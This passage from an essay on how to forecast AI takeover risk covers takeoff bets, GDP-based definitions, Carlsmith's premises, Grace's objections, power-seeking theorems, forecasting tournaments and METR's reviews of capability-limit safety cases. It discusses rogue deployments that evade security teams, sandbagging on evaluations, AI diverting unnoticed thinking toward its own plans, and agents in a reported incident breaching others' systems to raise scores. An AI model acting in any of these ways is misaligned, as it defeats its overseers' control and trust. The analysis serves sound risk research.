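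The gradual progress towards the medal, however, is poor evidence for a hard takeoff. The best AI scores at the olympiad were 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, an improvement of one problem a year. The even spacing is partly luck, since the papers differed in difficulty and the 2024 system had extra time, but the scores show no sudden jump. Christiano had also written that he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He could also have made the update depend on how AI reached gold, for instance by moving towards a hard takeoff only if AI went from no medal to gold within a year.

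Christiano expected to learn little about most other matters from the bet, which he called "just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. It resolved in good time, but it tested only the pace of progress. A gold medal does not show whether an AI's goals match its designers' intentions, and a failure would not have refuted anything in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives no date for superintelligence.

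### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The two men had looked for a better bet. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included $10 trillion of spending on training a single AI model and the world economy doubling within four years, both before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the $10 trillion of spending either, at least until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. But he was willing to bet on growth, because it was central to how he defined takeoff.

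Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, reports that Christiano's definition of slow takeoff had become widely used. Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth. At the recent rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes 23 years. The table applies the definition to four invented futures.

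| Growth of world output in successive years | Doubles in four years first? | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 50%, 100% | Yes | Slow |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 30%, 100% | No | Fast |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 84%, 100% | Yes, just | Slow |
| 5% a year until AI kills everyone | It never doubles that fast | Undefined |

In the third future, growth jumps from 3% to 84% in a single year. The definition counts this as slow, though few people would, because output still doubles over a four-year period that includes three ordinary years. A question writer could fix this by also requiring growth of at least 15% in each of the four years.

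The fourth future is a bigger problem, because it is roughly what Yudkowsky expects. He told Christiano that growth would probably stay at about 5% a year and then everyone would fall over dead. He thinks world output tends to return to its trend whatever happens, until an AI can build what it wants without the human economy.

Christiano offered a bet with a lower threshold, giving a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Four such years would raise output by at least 46%, well short of a doubling. He admitted that the terms were unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. The sceptic in such a bet can pay in advance and collect a larger sum later if the world survives, which solves the problem of payment but doesn't help either side learn anything sooner.

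Christiano did not expect any single question to decide the matter. Worldviews, he wrote, are seldom falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

### Losing control before output moves

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks growth is the wrong thing to watch. His essay's subtitle includes the phrase "Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates". He is concerned with the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and he expects it to come before world output accelerates. If he is right, a four-year doubling would come too late to serve as a warning.

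Simple arithmetic supports him. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so if one company's AI added $200 billion, the total would rise by less than 0.2%, which economists could not distinguish from ordinary variation. Yet that company might be using its best models mainly for its own research, where they produce nothing for sale. A reader suggested looking at individual countries instead. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure, because growth should speed up there first, but he thought most of his objections still applied.

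Growth can also fail to appear for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers that governments might stop AI from changing housing or medicine, in which case capability could rise gradually for years while output hardly moved. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* also distinguishes capability from output, and concludes that weak growth is a reason to expect a slow takeoff with little economic effect rather than a sudden one.

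Some definitions avoid this problem by referring to what AI could do if people used it. Cotra once described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. In Open Philanthropy's definition, takeoff starts with AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact, and ends with AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks. Both definitions are closer to the abilities that risk arguments are about. But no statistical office publishes figures for an economy in which everyone has adopted AI, so a judge would have to estimate them.

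The contrary view is that slow adoption limits AI's power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. On this view, an AI gets most of its power from the people who deploy it, so a model without access to banks or power stations can do little to them. Economic growth would then be a reasonable warning sign, because AI would have to be in use throughout the economy before it could threaten everyone.

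The two sides disagree about whether an AI needs permission to gain power. If it can break into computers or persuade people to act for it, it can gain power that economists will not record as adoption. Otherwise, Kokotajlo's sequence of events is unlikely. Growth figures will not resolve this disagreement, since both sides can expect ordinary growth for the next few years. Tests of what AI agents can reach without authorisation would be much more informative, and researchers could run them now.

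### The profit test for AGI

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The definition mattered to both companies because Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

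The profit test has merits as a contract term, because accountants can estimate profits and neither company has to decide whether a machine understands anything. But it measures profit rather than capability. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as proof of AGI. The test could also miss AGI. If several companies had systems that could do any job, competition might push prices down so far that none of them made much profit.

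The test is also a poor restatement of a limit claim. A very profitable chatbot might be unable to resist shutdown, and an AI that escaped from a laboratory before release could be dangerous without having earned anything. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel can at least examine what the system does, but its members will need to agree on a definition.

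## The claim that AI could overpower humanity

Arguments about catastrophe concern what AI could achieve against people's opposition, whereas medals, growth figures and profits measure what it achieves with their cooperation. Some writers therefore define the level of capability by what AI could do despite that opposition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls this level a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world.

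Bostrom thought that whether the leading AI project gained such an advantage would depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was and how fast AI was improving. If ability, measured on some scale with real units, doubles every year, a project six months ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as capable. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes the project 67 million times as capable.

A decisive strategic advantage is hard to observe until it is used, which is too late for a forecast. Bostrom discusses a possible example, the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't take over the world, and nobody can rerun those years to find out whether it could have. The claim that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could overpower humanity is also true by definition. Evidence can bear on which abilities would give an AI that advantage, and how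 much of each it would need.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that have three properties but need not be all-powerful. First, they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military, business and political strategy. Second, they make and carry out plans, using models of the world. Third, those models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

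This is a much lower threshold than DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, since such a system could be very bad at most other tasks. Carlsmith also counts the combined power that many systems seize, so no single system has to defeat everyone. He chose 2070 as his deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability in 2021 | Running product | Could a judge settle it? |
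|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI with the three properties is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Yes, with a fixed list of tasks |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% | Largely, from what companies do |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that would | 40% | 21% | No |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Yes, if investigators can agree on the cause |
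| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | No |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | No |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. David Thorstad restates the premises without those conditions, which would make simple multiplication invalid.

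In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Being certain of premises 1 and 2 would have raised his 2021 figure only to 9.9%, so if he kept the same structure, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise. Even if systems with all three properties arrived tomorrow and every company rushed to use them, the 2021 estimate would only roughly double, and premises 3 to 5 would account for nearly all the remaining doubt.

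Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also bias the answer. Someone who is almost sure of doom but hesitates to put any step above 90% will get at most 53% after six steps. Carlsmith added an appendix on this kind of problem, and calls his estimate "highly-unstable".

To turn premise 1 into a question, an evaluator would have to fix the list of tasks and say how to test for awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to the six premises but includes a different condition, which is that some AI systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. A model could pass a test of that and still poorly understand what it would gain from controlling a power grid, so the question has to specify which kind of awareness counts.

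Premise 4 makes the best forecasting question, because it has a date and a number. A trillion dollars is about 1% of a year's world output, so the damage would be enormous but leave people able to respond. It would be hard to establish why the AI caused the damage. If an AI agent shuts down a country's ports, it may have been seeking control or may have misread an instruction, so the resolution criteria would have to specify who examines its records and what they must find.

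Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering projects, one of which developers may never seriously attempt. Premise 5 requires the loss of human control to be permanent, which no one can observe by 2070, and if people had lost control, forecasting sites might no longer be running. Premise 6 is a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about a comfortable life under AI rule and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

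### How large an advantage would be enough

Much of the dispute about premise 5 concerns how far the AI would surpass people. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that the usual argument moves too quickly from "superhuman", meaning somewhat more capable than the most capable person, to "able to take control from everyone". People owe most of their power to knowledge and tools accumulated by earlier people. For example, a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

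Her best example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might contribute a lot to a project of that size. But anyone who expects it to invent better weapons by itself is equating one mind with a society, and underestimates the workforce needed by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

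Other species do not show that the more intelligent side wins. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats. Carlsmith discusses the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

Grace proposes a better quantity, the total amount of thinking that AI systems do. Slightly more thinking than von Neumann did would probably not be enough to take over the world, but as much as a million modern civilisations do probably would be. The share of thinking that AI systems direct at taking power, instead of at their assigned work, matters as much as the total. If they do as much thinking as ten million people, and 1% of it goes unnoticed into their own plans, those plans receive the work of a hundred thousand people, equivalent to one Manhattan Project.

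Her objection is therefore strong against a single clever machine but much weaker against millions of copies. But the Manhattan Project also had a government's money, land and factories. AI systems would have to acquire these without alarming anyone, so a forecaster who counts only the number of copies will overestimate what they can do.

An AI's advantage over people also depends on the tools people have. An AI that paints faster than an artist of 2015 may hardly be faster than an artist of 2022 with image-generating software. Similarly, AI agents would face opponents equipped with other AI. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and no AI is likely to forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Such limits are less reassuring in a contest, where an AI only has to be better than its opponents.

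Grace also reruns the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, have abilities far beyond any individual's, and seek power, yet few people expect them to exterminate humanity. The natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part. She accepts that this may be the difference, but then the argument about AI has to include it as a premise. Stating this premise would help forecasters, who could track how much of a company's work its AI agents do without any person able to refuse or even notice.

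How long the warning would last depends on how quickly AI passes through the human range. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997. In eight months, the leading models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from under 1% to 100% on a favourable setup. Nobody knows whether AI will acquire the skills that bring power as slowly as it mastered chess or as quickly as it improved at these games. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how the argument could justify near-certainty.

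### Theorems about optimal agents

If mathematicians could prove that capable AI seeks power, we would not have to wait for evidence of it. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt at such a proof in 2021. In a small version of their argument, an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. Each goal assigns 1, 2 and 3 points to the three outcomes in a different order, so there are six possible goals. For four of the six, the AI has to stay on to get the highest score. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 outcomes, it would have to stay on for 99% of the possible goals. The optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown for most goals.

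Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems fall well short of what the argument for catastrophe requires. They count the goals that favour power-seeking, but developers don't choose goals at random, so the count shows at most that developers should apply some judgement. The theorems are also about keeping options open, whereas premise 5 requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

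An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to that conclusion by assuming more. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent adds up the value it places on each. The agent prefers to drain resources from a region it is indifferent to if it can use them better elsewhere. If Earth is such a region, people die. This result depends on assuming that the AI is indifferent to what happens on Earth, which is the question at issue.

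Both theorems describe agents that choose the best action for a given goal, and nobody has shown that training produces such agents. Developers reward a model for certain behaviour, and the model learns internal processes that earn the reward. Those processes may be complex, and the reward need not become the model's own goal. Similarly, a person who takes a job for the salary may come to care about the work or the colleagues, or may not care about the job at all.

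Thorstad also objects that the models describe a "wise fool", an AI clever enough to defeat humanity against active opposition but too simple to represent the reasons not to. Existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements, but this doesn't show that they would act on them, since a fraudster can also predict what people will call wrong. Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately, and asks for an argument that AI would have too little of either.

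He is right that the theorems don't apply to trained systems, but that doesn't settle whether those systems are dangerous. A model whose goals differ from its reward could be less dangerous than the optimal agent, or it could have a goal that nobody thought to test for.

### Whether hard tasks require seeking power

Some defenders of the argument don't rely on either theorem. They think planning towards a goal is so effective that anything able to do really hard tasks will do a lot of it, and that such planning leads to acquiring resources and removing obstacles. They expect an AI without that tendency to be too weak for what people want from it. They add that even if someone built a capable AI that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

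Critics answer that training can give a system a skill without giving it a general drive. A programming agent might understand that controlling the world's computers would help it finish its program, but still just write the program because that is what training shaped it to do. Human behavior offers evidence for both sides. Reaching the Moon required people to plan backwards from the goal, but experts do much of their daily work from trained habit, and few very capable people try to rule the world.

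As it stands, the defenders' reply is another limit claim. If an AI does something difficult and seeks no power, they can say that the task wasn't hard enough. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, but proving a theorem doesn't require power over anyone, so a defender can reasonably exclude it. The remedy is to list the hard tasks beforehand, such as running a business for a year against human competitors or defending a network against professional attackers. Evaluators would then check whether the systems that succeed take more money, access or computing power than the task needs.

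The Hugging Face incident gives the defenders some support, because OpenAI's agents went through other people's computer systems in search of a better score. But this falls far short of lasting control over human institutions, and we can't tell from the incident whether better training would have removed the behaviour or whether the agents' competence depended on it.

The part of the reply about rivals is easier to test. A developer could train two versions of one model, penalise only one for taking access it doesn't need, and compare their success on the listed tasks. If the penalised version did nearly as well, competition would put little pressure on developers to drop the penalty. A large gap would support the defenders, at least for that level of ability.

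### What the forecasting studies found

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the survey that gave 2050 as the median year for AGI, has tried to find out whether discussion or early evidence could bring the two sides together. From June to October 2022, it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody could score a forecast about 2100, the organisers also had participants predict what other groups would say. This rewards participants for knowing other forecasters' views rather than for predicting the future accurately.

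| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the differences, and early results haven't shown who the better judges are. The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 and the experts gave it 8.6%, so both groups were too sceptical about progress. But the institute found no relation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their forecasts of catastrophe.

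For its next study, in 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The study's definition covered both extinction and a collapse in which, for example, fewer than a million people remained for a million years. The million-year condition defines permanence precisely, but no judge could check whether it had been met.

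The two groups worked together to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change what they believed about the larger question. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even a top crux would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or one percentage point out of twenty.

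An example with invented numbers shows how a good question can do so little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster starts at 20%, thinks a yes is 60% likely, and would move to 24% after a yes. To be consistent, they must fall to 14% after a no. A sceptic starts at 0.12%, thinks a yes is 10% likely, and would move to 1% after a yes or 0.02% after a no. A yes raises both forecasts but widens the gap from about 20 percentage points to 23, because the sceptic still doubts every later step. A no narrows the gap to about 14 points.

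The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about speed, and whether people will have time to respond. It is encouraging that forecasters can measure speed, but five or seven years of measurements may not be enough.

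In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its first results, the average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. These forecasts, like the 2026 survey on AGI, are mainly relevant to premise 1. The panel's definition of AGI is also stricter than that premise, since it covers 90% of non-physical work. An AI could acquire the few abilities that bring power well before it could do most office jobs.

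### Limited capability as a safety claim

Developers and evaluators now use the same idea in reverse, arguing that today's models are safe because they are too weak to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case that misalignment poses little risk into eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The others concern the models' goals, the company's safeguards and whether it has considered the right threats.

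In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of alignment training or safeguards. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

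METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used this defence, relying partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. For Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) could also cite weeks of public use without a major incident. That is real evidence, but it is available only once a model is in use.

The term "limited" needs a defined capability level, just as "sufficiently advanced" does. The most useful one so far comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The report defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means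 to make it highly robust against attempts to find and remove it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

A forecaster could make this testable by asking whether, before the end of 2027, an AI agent in a faithful copy of a company's systems will start an unauthorised deployment and keep it running for 30 days while a professional security team tries to remove it. A yes would refute the defence for that model and anything stronger, though it wouldn't show whether the model would try this unprompted. It also wouldn't establish premise 5, because surviving inside one company is much easier than defeating every government. A no would support the defence only if the model had done its best, because a capable model that deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, would produce the same result as a weak one.

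The defence can also fail without any AI doing anything alarming. It depends on an upper bound on ability, and a test provides one only if models fail part of it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the model's mistakes in judging what mattered and partly on a little extra information from Anthropic.

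According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, and the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Once evaluators can no longer find tasks that a model fails, the claim that "its capabilities are limited" becomes an extrapolation from older models, and a reviewer should say so. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its case.

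The warning could come too late if the reviews take too long. The report covered models up to mid-July, and METR's review appeared on 20 October, about 97 days later. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If ability grows at that rate and danger begins two doublings above the strongest model reviewed, a 97-day review leaves 165 days to act. If danger begins one doubling above, it leaves 34 days. Time horizons may be a poor guide to the ability to evade a security team, so these figures show only how quickly the margin shrinks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it hard to put a confident bound on the risk even a few months ahead.

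More access would help, but it wouldn't guarantee a clear answer. METR had far more access to private data when it studied research at Anthropic, yet much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine it.

Companies might also prevent an unfavourable verdict from appearing. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In the assessment of four companies, each could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its private information. If a forecasting question resolves yes only when an evaluator announces that a model is no longer too weak, it could therefore resolve no because a company blocked the announcement. The resolution criteria should set a date for each review, and treat the defence that the model is too weak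 as over if the review is missing or the reviewers can't find the model's limits.
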